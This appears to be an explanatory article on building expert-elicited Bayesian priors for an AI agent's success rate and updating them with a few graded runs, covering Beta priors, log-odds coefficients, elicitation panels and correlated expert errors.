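# Combining Expert-Elicited Priors with Sparse Outcome Data in AI Evaluations

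## What an expert prior is and why evaluators want one

An expert prior is a probability distribution that records what experts believe about an unknown quantity, and how sure they are, before anyone has seen the test results. In AI evaluation, this quantity is usually a success rate, the share of tasks of some kind that an AI system would complete if it attempted many of them. Evaluators are interested in expert priors when they can run only a few attempts.

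The same invented example illustrates every step of the method. An evaluator is testing an agent, a language model that works through a task over many steps and calls software tools as it goes. The tasks are long, their instructions are ambiguous, and the agent has search tools. Before the test, several experts scored how well the agent would do on an ordinary task (the baseline) and how much length, ambiguity and search tools would each raise or lower its chances of success. The evaluator then runs the agent once on each of ten tasks and grades each run as a success or a failure, and two runs succeed.

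Two successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 20%. However, an agent with a true rate of 10% would produce exactly two successes about 19% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 40% would do so about 12% of the time. Ten runs don't distinguish these agents very well, and the experts' opinions are the only other information the evaluator has.

### Why the runs are so few

Samples of this size are common in evaluations of frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports ten attempts by the Anthropic model at a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in three of the ten attempts. Other models in the comparison had 5 to 15 attempts, depending on how much text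 the institute allowed them to generate.

Money is one reason outcome data are sparse. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making agent tests cheaper, puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in its comparison. The experiments in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) cost about $8,650 for a single pass over every combination of agent, model and platform, so ten repetitions would have cost about $86,500. The researchers instead repeated two portions of the study three times.

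Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers compute a score from one run per task. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see whether that practice gives reliable estimates. Runs on the same task diverged early, often within the first few percent of the generated text, and the small differences grew into different strategies. They recommend several runs per task, which costs more.

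Expert labour is the other large cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a test of contract understanding with 510 labelled documents. Law students annotated the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed them, at an estimated $2 million.

### Bayes' rule for a success rate

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a prior opinion with results. Write p for the agent's success rate. The prior assigns a plausibility to each possible value of p. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results at each value of p, and the posterior is the updated distribution that comes from multiplying the two:

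posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × likelihood(p)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the posterior's total probability equal 1. In the example, the probability of exactly two successes in ten is about 30% if p is 0.2 and about 4% if p is 0.5. The results therefore multiply the odds of 0.2 against 0.5 by roughly seven, whatever the prior was.

For success rates, statisticians usually write the prior as a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). The likelihood of s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying the two only adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

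Beta(a, b) prior, then s successes and f failures → Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, called pseudo-outcomes, to the real outcomes.

An evaluator who wants to leave the experts out can start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After two successes and eight failures, the posterior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25 and a central 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.52. The mean is higher than the raw success rate of 0.20 because the prior adds one pseudo-success and one pseudo-failure. The evaluator can be about 97% sure that the agent fails more often than it succeeds, but can say little beyond that. If the attempts are treated as independent, the same calculation for the AI Security Institute's three successes in ten gives an interval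 from 0.11 to 0.61.

More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. Forty runs with the same 20% success rate would give an interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.35, which is about half as wide but takes four times as many runs.

The usual textbook error bar doesn't solve this problem. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For two successes in ten runs, it extends from −0.05 to 0.45, although a success rate can't be negative. If all ten runs had failed, it would have zero width, implying certainty that the agent never succeeds. Bowyer and colleagues found that even in simulated tests with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small tests, they recommend either the Beta posterior from a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian alternative. These methods represent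 the uncertainty more accurately but don't reduce it.

The Beta calculation also depends on how the evaluator chose the runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the luck of an individual run from the luck of which tasks happened to be in the test. If M tasks come independently from some larger population, the variance of the average pass rate is

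(τ² + average within-task variance) / M

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task. With one run per task, the two terms in the numerator add up to exactly μ(1−μ), where μ is the average success rate over the population. That is the variance of a single coin toss with probability μ, so the simple Beta update is right for ten different tasks run once each. Repeating the same ten tasks would shrink only the within-task term. Ten runs of a single task would reveal a good deal about that task and almost nothing about the population. And no number of runs, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

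### How many runs a prior is worth

Since a and b act as counts, their sum measures the strength of the prior. Statisticians call it the prior effective sample size: the number of graded outcomes that would carry as much information as the prior does. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) defines it for medicine as the number of patients who would have to provide data to generate the same amount of information. The posterior mean then becomes a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate, where n is the number of real outcomes:

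posterior mean = (a+b)/(a+b+n) × prior mean + n/(a+b+n) × observed rate

Three priors with the same mean of 0.5 can lead to very different posteriors after the same two successes in ten. Beta(1, 1) carries as much weight as two outcomes and gives a posterior mean of 0.25. Beta(5, 5) carries as much weight as ten, the size of the whole test, and gives 0.35. Beta(20, 20) carries as much weight as forty and gives 0.44, so the test hardly changes the estimate. An evaluator who accepts the last prior is claiming that the experts' opinion is as informative as forty runs of the agent. If that is true, the evaluator needs far fewer runs, but if it is false, the prior outweighs the only direct evidence. Later steps therefore check the prior against the outcomes and reduce its weight where the two disagree.

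The effective sample size of a Beta prior is a+b. Other kinds of prior have no such obvious count, and the formulas proposed for them can disagree badly. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) applies several formulas to the same heavy-tailed prior, a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and gets answers of 33, 67 and 133 observations. The paper proposes a test for choosing among them. After N new observations, the expected effective sample size of the posterior should equal the prior's effective sample size plus N. Of the formulas compared, only the paper's own passes, and it gives 67. It divides the information in the prior by the information in one observation, and averages that ratio over the prior.

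Even for the uniform prior, how many outcomes the prior is worth depends on how they are counted. Its parameters add up to two, but the formula of Neuenschwander and colleagues gives zero when they apply it to the probability itself and two when they apply it to the log-odds. A difference of two hardly matters when the test has a thousand outcomes, but it is a fifth of the test when there are only ten.

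### Factors and log-odds

The experts in the example scored a baseline and three factors rather than estimating p directly, so someone has to combine these scores into a single success rate. Adding and subtracting percentages does not work, because if the baseline were 50% and length and ambiguity each took away 30 points, the success rate would be −10%.

Logistic regression avoids the problem by adding effects on a different scale. The odds of success are p/(1−p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 25% has −1.10, and rates of 10% and 90% have −2.20 and +2.20. Log-odds can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a sum of effects always converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. For the example the model is:

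log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁ × length + β₂ × ambiguity + β₃ × tools

Each factor equals 1 if the task has it and 0 if not. The term β₀ is the log-odds of success on the baseline task, which is short and clear and comes without search tools. Each of the other β's is a coefficient, the amount by which its factor raises or lowers the log-odds of success with the other factors held fixed. A hypothetical coefficient of −1 for length would multiply the odds of success by 0.37. The drop in percentage points would be smaller if success was nearly certain to begin with, so a 50% success rate would fall to 27%, but a 90% rate only to 77%.

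An expert prior for this model is a distribution over the baseline and the three coefficients. For instance, it has to represent both the experts' belief that ambiguity probably hurts and their uncertainty about how much.

The evaluator can learn very little about the separate coefficients from ten runs. All ten tasks are long and ambiguous and come with search tools, so the results give information only about the sum β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃. With the uniform prior, the 95% interval for that sum runs from about −2.75 to 0.07. A large penalty for length combined with a small one for ambiguity fits the results exactly as well as the reverse. To judge which factor is responsible, the evaluator needs the experts' views or further runs on other kinds of task.

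Evaluators already use regression models of this family for AI benchmarks, though not necessarily with expert priors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses generalized linear mixed models, a class that includes logistic regression with extra terms for random variation, such as differences between questions. These models estimate each question's difficulty as well as overall accuracy. According to NIST's summary, evaluators more often simply average the question scores, and may not make clear whether they mean accuracy on that benchmark or on a wider class of questions.

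### Priors that do not come from experts

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the term prior elicitation only for the structured process of drawing out a specialist's subjective knowledge and expressing it as a probability distribution. It distinguishes the resulting priors from those an analyst builds from databases or earlier studies, and from those meant to influence the result as little as possible.

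The uniform Beta(1, 1) belongs to the last group. Vague priors need more care on the log-odds scale, where a very wide distribution concentrates on extreme success rates. A normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1,000, which an evaluator might choose to express ignorance, puts more than 99% of its weight on success rates below 1% or above 99%. Mikkola and colleagues advise against such practically flat priors because they cause problems in the posterior.

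A prior can also come from the recorded results of other systems, a method called empirical Bayes. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, built one for a competition in which programs predict how AI systems will do on new benchmarks from at most 31 revealed outcomes. They took the prior mean m from about 17.7 million public responses and made the prior count as much as two observed outcomes. After s successes in n outcomes, the predicted success rate is (2m + s)/(2 + n), so the prior's weight is 2/(n + 2), which is 17% after ten outcomes and 6% after 31.

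Ergun and colleagues found that using public data to set the prior's mean did not improve predictions over setting it at 0.5. They measured squared error, averaged over test sizes from 0 to 31 outcomes, on 79 pairs of system and benchmark. The prior from public data had an error of 0.2003, while a prior of the same strength with a mean of 0.5 had a marginally lower error of 0.1996. Strength mattered more, since the error rose to 0.2288 when they kept the means from public data but counted them as 32 outcomes instead of two. They had tuned the method on these same 79 pairs, so the figures are exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that an informative prior must beat a vague one.

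One likely reason for the poor showing is that past results often do not match the case at hand. For 46 of the 79 pairs, Ergun and colleagues had no usable average for the particular model and used a global average over all systems instead. An expert can in principle do better in such cases, since she can reason about a new agent or an unfamiliar kind of task from what she knows of its parts, but whether she does is an empirical question. In a review of elicitation methods, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan hold that an elicitation succeeds if it faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is objectively true. An evaluator who has to report a success rate also needs the opinion to be accurate.

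### Origins

Expressing an opinion through imaginary data is an old idea. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) recommended a "device of imaginary results" for probabilities that are hard to judge directly. A person imagines results, considers what they would then believe, and works backwards to the prior. Good's example is the probability that a certain man is telepathic. Guessing 20 random digits correctly would happen by luck once in 10^20 trials, so anyone who would think telepathy more likely than not after the man did it must already have given it a probability above about 10^−20. If three correct guesses would not persuade the same person, their prior must be below about 10^−3.

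Research on eliciting priors from other people began in the 1960s. In 1980 Joseph Kadane and colleagues published a method for linear regression, which is related to logistic regression but predicts a quantity rather than a success or failure. According to *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, the expert considers cases with stated values of the factors and gives fractiles of the outcome for each, such as the value the expert thinks it has an even chance of exceeding. The statistician then derives a prior for the coefficients from these answers.

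Medical researchers then began using informative priors in practice, mostly based on data from past trials. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease, in which 24 patients received the drug and only six received a placebo. Using a prior for the placebo response based on eight earlier trials saved the investigators time and money. The prior was worth fewer observations than the number of placebo patients in those trials, because the trials differed from one another.

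Expert elicitation has spread less. Mikkola and colleagues found that it is still not a routine part of Bayesian analysis, which they attribute to a shortage of general methods, convenient software and convincing success stories. AI evaluation has no agreed protocol for it either. Researchers in AI risk modelling, who estimate how likely AI systems are to cause various harms, use expert judgement where data are scarce. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibrating these judgements against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge and adds that groups of experts diverge. An evaluator who wants an expert prior for an agent therefore has to combine existing methods, taking the questions for the experts from general statistics and risk modelling, and many of the methods for limiting a prior's influence from clinical trials.

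## Asking experts for the coefficients

Each expert in the example has to supply four numbers: the log-odds of success on the baseline task, and the coefficients for length, ambiguity and search tools. But few people think in log-odds. Mikkola and colleagues point out that many parameters, unlike the weight of a star, have meaning only within their statistical model. Logistic coefficients are among these, so the evaluator has to ask about something more familiar and derive the coefficients from the answers.

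### Scores on a scale

The quickest approach is to have the expert score each factor from −3 (hurts a lot) to +3 (helps a lot), with 0 for no effect. The analyst then multiplies each score by a fixed amount of log-odds. Suppose one expert expects the agent to succeed on 80% of baseline tasks, which is 1.39 in log-odds, and scores length at −2, ambiguity at −1 and search tools at +1. If each point equals 0.5, her coefficients are −1, −0.5 and +0.5. The log-odds for the tasks in the test are 1.39 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.39, a success rate of about 60%.

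An expert could score a dozen factors this way in a few minutes. But the expert in this example never said how much a point was worth. If the analyst had chosen 1.0 instead of 0.5, the same scores would have given a success rate of 35%. Experts may also use the scale differently, so one person's −2 and another's −1 can express the same belief.

Uncertainty about the scores is also hard to judge, because it accumulates when the coefficients are added. Four independent normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 look moderate individually, but their sum has a standard deviation of 2, which puts the 95% interval for the success rate at 2% to 98%. *Logistic regression models* (2025) addresses this by having the analyst first pick a distribution for the success probability, such as a particular Beta, and then look for coefficient priors that approximately reproduce it.

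### Success rates for described tasks

Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson proposed in 1996 to ask for success probabilities instead. *Statistical Reasoning* (2018) gives their reason, which is that people typically have prior information about the probabilities and not about the coefficients. The result is called a conditional means prior, since the expert states the average outcome to expect under given conditions. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) sets out the procedure. The analyst describes as many types of task as there are coefficients, the expert gives a success probability μ for each, and the coefficients follow from

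β = X⁻¹ logit(μ)

where X is a table with one row per type of task, showing which factors are present, and logit converts each probability to log-odds.

In the example, the analyst could describe the baseline task and three variants that each add one factor. Suppose the same expert says 80% for the baseline, 60% if the task is long, 70% if it is ambiguous and 87% if the agent has search tools. Subtracting the baseline's log-odds from each variant's gives coefficients of −0.98 for length, −0.54 for ambiguity and +0.51 for tools. These are close to the coefficients from her scores at 0.5 per point. An analyst who prefers the −3 to +3 scale can therefore use a few such questions to estimate how much a point should be worth.

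To express uncertainty, the expert gives a Beta distribution for each type of task. A Beta(8, 2) for the baseline, for instance, has a mean of 80%. Converting independent Beta priors to the scale of the coefficients gives a density proportional to

μ₁^a₁ (1−μ₁)^b₁ × μ₂^a₂ (1−μ₂)^b₂ × …

with one pair of terms for each type of task. This has the same form as the likelihood of a logistic regression in which the agent had a₁ successes and b₁ failures on the first type, and so on. The conditional means prior is thus another case of Good's imaginary data, as *Synthetic Priors* notes, with the expert choosing the tasks on which the imaginary runs took place.

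The choice of tasks matters a lot. With the four types above, the log-odds for a long, ambiguous task with search tools equal the sum of the answers for the three variants minus twice the answer for the baseline. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale and the errors are independent, the result has a standard deviation of 1.32. The expert's 95% interval for the tasks in the test then runs from 10% to 95%, although each of her answers was much more precise.

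The analyst could instead ask about a long, ambiguous task with search tools, and then about three variants that each lack one of these features. The answers still determine all four coefficients, but the expert now directly estimates the success rate the evaluator cares about. With the same mean and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for that rate is 35% to 80%. The baseline becomes the uncertain quantity, but this matters little if the test contains no baseline tasks.

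For factors that vary by degree, *Bayesian multivariate logistic regression for superiority and inferiority decision-making* (2022), a paper on comparing treatments, uses success probabilities at a low and a high value of the factor. If an expert expects 70% success on one-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks, the implied coefficient is −0.24 per hour. The paper specifies the two probabilities separately for each treatment, which also shows whether the factor matters more under one treatment than another. Evaluators could do the same for task length with and without search tools.

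Concrete questions are harder for experts to answer than scores, and they bring problems of their own. Small differences between answers near 0% or 100% produce large coefficients. The gap between 95% and 98% is 0.95 in log-odds, almost as large as the effect of length in the example, yet an expert may well choose between the two by rounding. Her answers may also conflict with the model. Someone who gave the four answers above might put a long, ambiguous task with tools at 35%, where the model implies 59%. She may have been careless, or she may believe that length and ambiguity make each other worse, in which case the model needs another coefficient for the combination.

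Four answers for four coefficients always fit exactly, so they can't reveal such a conflict. It therefore helps to ask about more types of task than there are coefficients. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) describes a method in which the expert picks settings she feels able to judge and gives probabilities for the outcomes there, from which the analyst infers the prior. If an expert finds it hard to state a whole distribution, *Statistical Reasoning* suggests asking instead for a lower and an upper bound between which she is virtually certain the success probability lies. If she can't rule anything out and answers 0 and 1 for every type of task, the resulting prior should be roughly uniform on the success probabilities.

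### Conclusions from imagined results

Experts can also say what they would conclude after results that haven't happened. This is Good's device again, and it is most useful for finding out how strongly someone holds an opinion. Suppose the expert expects a 60% success rate on the tasks in the test. The analyst asks what rate she would expect if she then saw five runs and all of them failed. For a Beta prior with mean m that is worth n₀ outcomes, the answer should be

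m × n₀ / (n₀ + 5)

If she says 45%, her prior is Beta(9, 6), which has the same weight as 15 outcomes. If she says 30%, it is Beta(3, 2), which has the same weight as five.

The calculation assumes that she revises her opinion by Bayes' rule, which she may not do, but a second question can check this. With a Beta(9, 6) prior, five successes in five runs should raise her expectation to 70%. If she says 85%, that answer on its own implies a prior worth three outcomes, and no single Beta prior fits both of her answers. She might still have a sensible reason. For example, five straight failures might make her suspect a fault in the test setup, a suspicion that a Beta prior for the agent's success rate can't represent.

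To recover all the coefficients this way, we would need imagined results for at least four types of task and several questions about each. For the example, it makes more sense to ask the expert for success rates on described tasks and use one or two imagined results to check how much weight she wants her answers to carry.

### Counting a factor twice

A coefficient describes the effect of a factor with the other factors held fixed, which statisticians call a partial effect. Experts usually learn from experience in which the factors vary together. Long tasks tend to have ambiguous instructions, so an expert who recalls how agents fare on long tasks is recalling the effect of length and some of the effect of ambiguity. This overall difference between long and short tasks is the marginal effect of length. If the expert reports marginal effects for both factors and the analyst adds them, the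 analyst counts part of the drop in performance twice.

Suppose the expert has seen an agent attempt 200 tasks without search tools, and its success rates on each type of task agree with the coefficients she gave above:

| | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Long tasks | 12 of 20 | 37 of 80 | 49 of 100 |
| All | 76 of 100 | 51 of 100 | 127 of 200 |

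Overall, the agent succeeded on 78% of short tasks and 49% of long ones, a marginal effect of −1.31 in log-odds. Among tasks with clear instructions, it succeeded on 80% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, a partial effect of −0.98. For ambiguity, the marginal effect is −1.11 and the partial effect is −0.54. Adding both marginal effects to the log-odds of the 80% baseline gives a predicted success rate of 26% on tasks that are both long and ambiguous, but the agent succeeded on 37 of 80, or 46%. With search tools included, adding marginal effects instead of partial ones would lower the expert's prior for the test from 59% to 37%.

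The error comes from the correlation between the factors. If half the long tasks and half the short tasks had been ambiguous, the marginal effect of length would have been −0.97, nearly the same as the partial effect.

The questions about described tasks avoid the problem only if the descriptions are complete. An expert asked about "a long task" will probably imagine a typical long task, including its ambiguity. It is safer to show her two tasks with equally clear instructions, one taking an hour and the other eight, and ask for both success rates. Scores on a scale are more prone to the problem, since experts will naturally read "how much does length hurt?" as a question about long tasks in general.

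AI risk researchers face a similar problem when they split a cyberattack into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, avoid steps that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier step, so that they don't count one failure mechanism twice. They also ask for the probability of each step assuming the previous steps succeeded.

### Running the panel

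Most protocols for questioning several experts descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), its core principles are repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. SHELF, which Mikkola and colleagues name as one of the few actively developed tools for prior elicitation, is a common choice in statistics. AI risk researchers have used IDEA, a modified Delphi procedure whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Applied to the agent in the example, with some details from the methodology of Murray and colleagues, it would run as follows:

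1. The evaluator fixes the definitions in writing: which agent it is, how many attempts it gets, how many hours make a task long, and what counts as ambiguous. The experts learn the basics of probabilistic forecasting and practise on calibration exercises, questions with known answers that show whether their stated confidence is justified.
2. Each expert works alone and answers four questions about every type of task: the lowest plausible success rate, the highest plausible rate, the best guess, and how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the true rate lies between the two limits. She also writes down her reasons.
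3. The facilitator collects the answers, shows the experts where they disagree, and leads a discussion of the reasons.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers. She is free to leave the first set unchanged.
5. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically, for instance by averaging them, and shows the result to the experts for comment.

The four questions are meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts state a range first and then say how confident they are in it, rather than producing a range for a preset confidence level such as 90%. The analyst has to convert the ranges to a common confidence level before comparing them, because one expert may be 60% confident in their range and another 95%.

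The discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and the experts don't have to agree by the end. An expert may discover, for instance, that her colleague assumed the agent could ask the user for clarification.

### How AI risk researchers have done it

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of this approach, a two-hour online workshop on how much a language model would help a cybercrime group create malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security exercises, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one the language model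 could solve.

The researchers invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two of these were then unable to attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. Each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half for reading the materials and making a first estimate, five for discussion in one of two groups, and two and a half for a final estimate. The final estimates were:

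| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

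The experts all thought a more capable model would help attackers more, but the groups disagreed about how much. For the hardest task, group A's average answer amounts to a coefficient of about +2.0 over the 25% baseline, which multiplies the attackers' odds of success by nearly eight. Group B's amounts to about +0.6, which multiplies the odds by less than two. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought the exercises were too neat and isolated to provide much evidence about real malware development.

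Some of this gap may have come from the procedure. Before any discussion, the groups' estimates for the easiest task overlapped, and the highest, 75%, came from an expert in group B who lowered it to 30% after talking to the others. The experts discussed each task before making their first estimates for the next, so their private estimates were no longer independent from the second task on. One member of group B explained an estimate for the last task by referring to the discussion. Only five experts gave final estimates for the last three tasks, so the pilot is too small to show how much the groups influenced their members. An evaluator could keep the first estimates independent by collecting them for all tasks before any discussion.

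The wording also caused difficulties. Participants asked what defences the company had, how much time the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the task once or consistently. Some also felt drawn to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that the scenarios needed more detail. In their later methodology, a model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Experts also make their estimates over a longer period, and a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

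*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so an expert had to give about 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then give them again after a discussion led by experienced forecasters. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

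The experts differed most on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and less on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. A few answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

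This work did not use observed outcomes to revise the experts' estimates. The pilot used a Bayesian method to fit a smooth curve to the estimates, but it had no other data. The ransomware study calculated its risk figures by drawing randomly from distributions fitted to the experts' answers. Both studies used benchmark results as a condition in the question ("if the model can solve this task"), not as evidence about whether the answer was right. The methodology paper leaves comparison with real outcomes to future work and suggests registering predictions before uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much AI help improves people's performance.

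That paper does include one small check on expert judgement. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, and the reasons for them, then sent it to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. However, they had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and he said of one of the three only that the estimates felt a little high.

Risk modellers have few outcomes to learn from because they can't stage real attacks on companies. An evaluator with an agent and ten graded runs can ask experts the same questions and check their answers against the runs.

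### How exact the weights need to be

Experts may find it easier to say whether a factor helps or hurts than to say by how much, and research in psychology suggests that the direction alone can be useful. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that if experts choose the relevant factors and their signs, a model that weights them all equally can match or beat one with fitted weights when the sample is small. The equal-weight model is called "improper" because its weights do not come from fitting the data.

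The example shows why this can work. Suppose that the three factors are independent of one another and that each is present in half of all tasks. The correlation between a task's equally weighted total and its correctly weighted total is then

(sum of the sizes of the k coefficients) / √(k × sum of their squares)

If the expert's coefficients of −0.98, −0.54 and +0.51 are correct, the correlation is 0.95, so equal weights would put tasks in nearly the right order of difficulty, even though length matters almost twice as much as each of the other factors. Weights fitted to a handful of runs could easily be further off than equal weights, and the ten runs in the example can't separate the weights at all.

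Equal weights do much worse if a sign is wrong. For example, treating search tools as a hindrance would reduce the correlation to 0.47. Equal weights also do badly when one factor dominates. If only length had any effect, the correlation would be 0.58.

A more basic limit is that Dawes judged models by how well their scores correlated with outcomes, and a correlation doesn't depend on the baseline or the overall size of the weights. The success rate an evaluator needs to predict depends on both. If all three factors are given the average size of 0.68 and the baseline stays at 80%, the predicted success rate on the tasks in the test is 67%, compared with 59% from the expert's own coefficients. If the experts have time for only a few careful answers, those should be the signs and the success rate for tasks like those in the test. They can be rougher about how the total effect divides among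 the factors.

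## Turning the scores into a prior distribution

After the second round of questions, the analyst combines the panel's answers into one prior. The combined answers for the example are given below on the log-odds scale, with standard deviations that show how far off the experts think each estimate may be.

| | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.3 | 0.25 |
| Length | −1.0 | 0.25 |
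| Ambiguity | −0.6 | 0.20 |
| Search tools | +0.7 | 0.25 |

All ten tasks in the test are long and ambiguous and come with search tools, so the log-odds of success are 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.4, or a success rate of about 60%.

If the errors in the four estimates are independent, their variances also add up:

0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.25² = 0.2275

The sum therefore has a standard deviation of 0.48. If the errors are also normally distributed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 37% to 79%.

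The variance also determines how many graded outcomes the prior is worth. An evaluator who estimated the log-odds from n runs of an agent with success rate p would have a variance of about 1/(n × p(1−p)). Setting this equal to the variance of the prior and solving for n gives the prior effective sample size:

n = 1/(variance × p(1−p)) = 1/(0.2275 × 0.24) ≈ 18

A normal prior on the log-odds scale can't be updated by adding successes and failures, so it is convenient to replace it with a Beta distribution. Beta(12, 8) is a close match, with a mean of 60% and a 95% interval from 38% to 80%. On the log-odds scale, its mean is 0.43 and its standard deviation is 0.47, compared with 0.40 and 0.48 for the original. Matching both figures exactly would require roughly Beta(11.4, 7.8), but whole numbers are easier to work with. The rest of the example uses Beta(12, 8), which carries as much weight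 as 20 observed outcomes.

### When the errors are correlated

The figure of 18 depends on the four errors being independent, and they may well not be. An expert who underrates the agent in general will probably set the baseline too low, make the penalties for length and ambiguity too severe, and give search tools too little credit. All four errors then push the estimate down, so they don't cancel out.

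If ρ is the correlation between each pair of errors and s₁ to s₄ are the standard deviations, the variance of the sum is

(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²) + 2ρ × (s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + … + s₃s₄)

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises from 0.2275 to 0.565, and the prior is worth only about 7 outcomes.

Errors can also offset one another. Suppose an expert knows from experience that similar agents complete about 60% of long, ambiguous tasks with search tools, but doesn't know how much of the difficulty comes from length. If she has exaggerated the penalty for length, she has probably understated the penalty for ambiguity or set the baseline too high. Her errors are negatively correlated because she knows more about the total than about any of its parts.

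| Correlation between each pair of errors | Variance of the sum | 95% interval for the success rate | Prior effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.0925 | 45% to 73% | 45 |
| 0 | 0.2275 | 37% to 79% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 25% to 87% | 7 |
| 1 | 0.9025 | 19% to 91% | 5 |

The experts' ranges for each of the four numbers are the same in every row, so an analyst who collects only those ranges can't tell whether the prior should count for less than the ten test runs or for several times as much. Mikkola and colleagues consider it insufficient to elicit a prior one parameter at a time because the inferences depend on how the parameters behave jointly.

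One remedy is to ask the experts about the correlations indirectly. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, describes a method in which the expert imagines learning the true success rate for one type of task, then revises her estimates for the others. The figures in the first table imply success rates of 79% on baseline tasks and 57% on long but otherwise similar tasks. Suppose the analyst asks what rate the expert would expect on long tasks if a very large test had shown a rate of 85% on baseline tasks. If she considers the errors in her estimates of the baseline and the length penalty independent, she should move from 57% to 68%, because both rates rise by the same amount in log-odds. A correlation of 0.5 would take her to 72%, since the result would also make her think she had overestimated the penalty.

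Hosack asks the expert only for a revised best guess (the median), because people find it harder to revise a whole range. Each imagined result the analyst introduces also applies to all later questions, so the expert never has to forget one. With four types of task, six such questions are needed, although the analyst can stop earlier if further results would no longer change the expert's mind.

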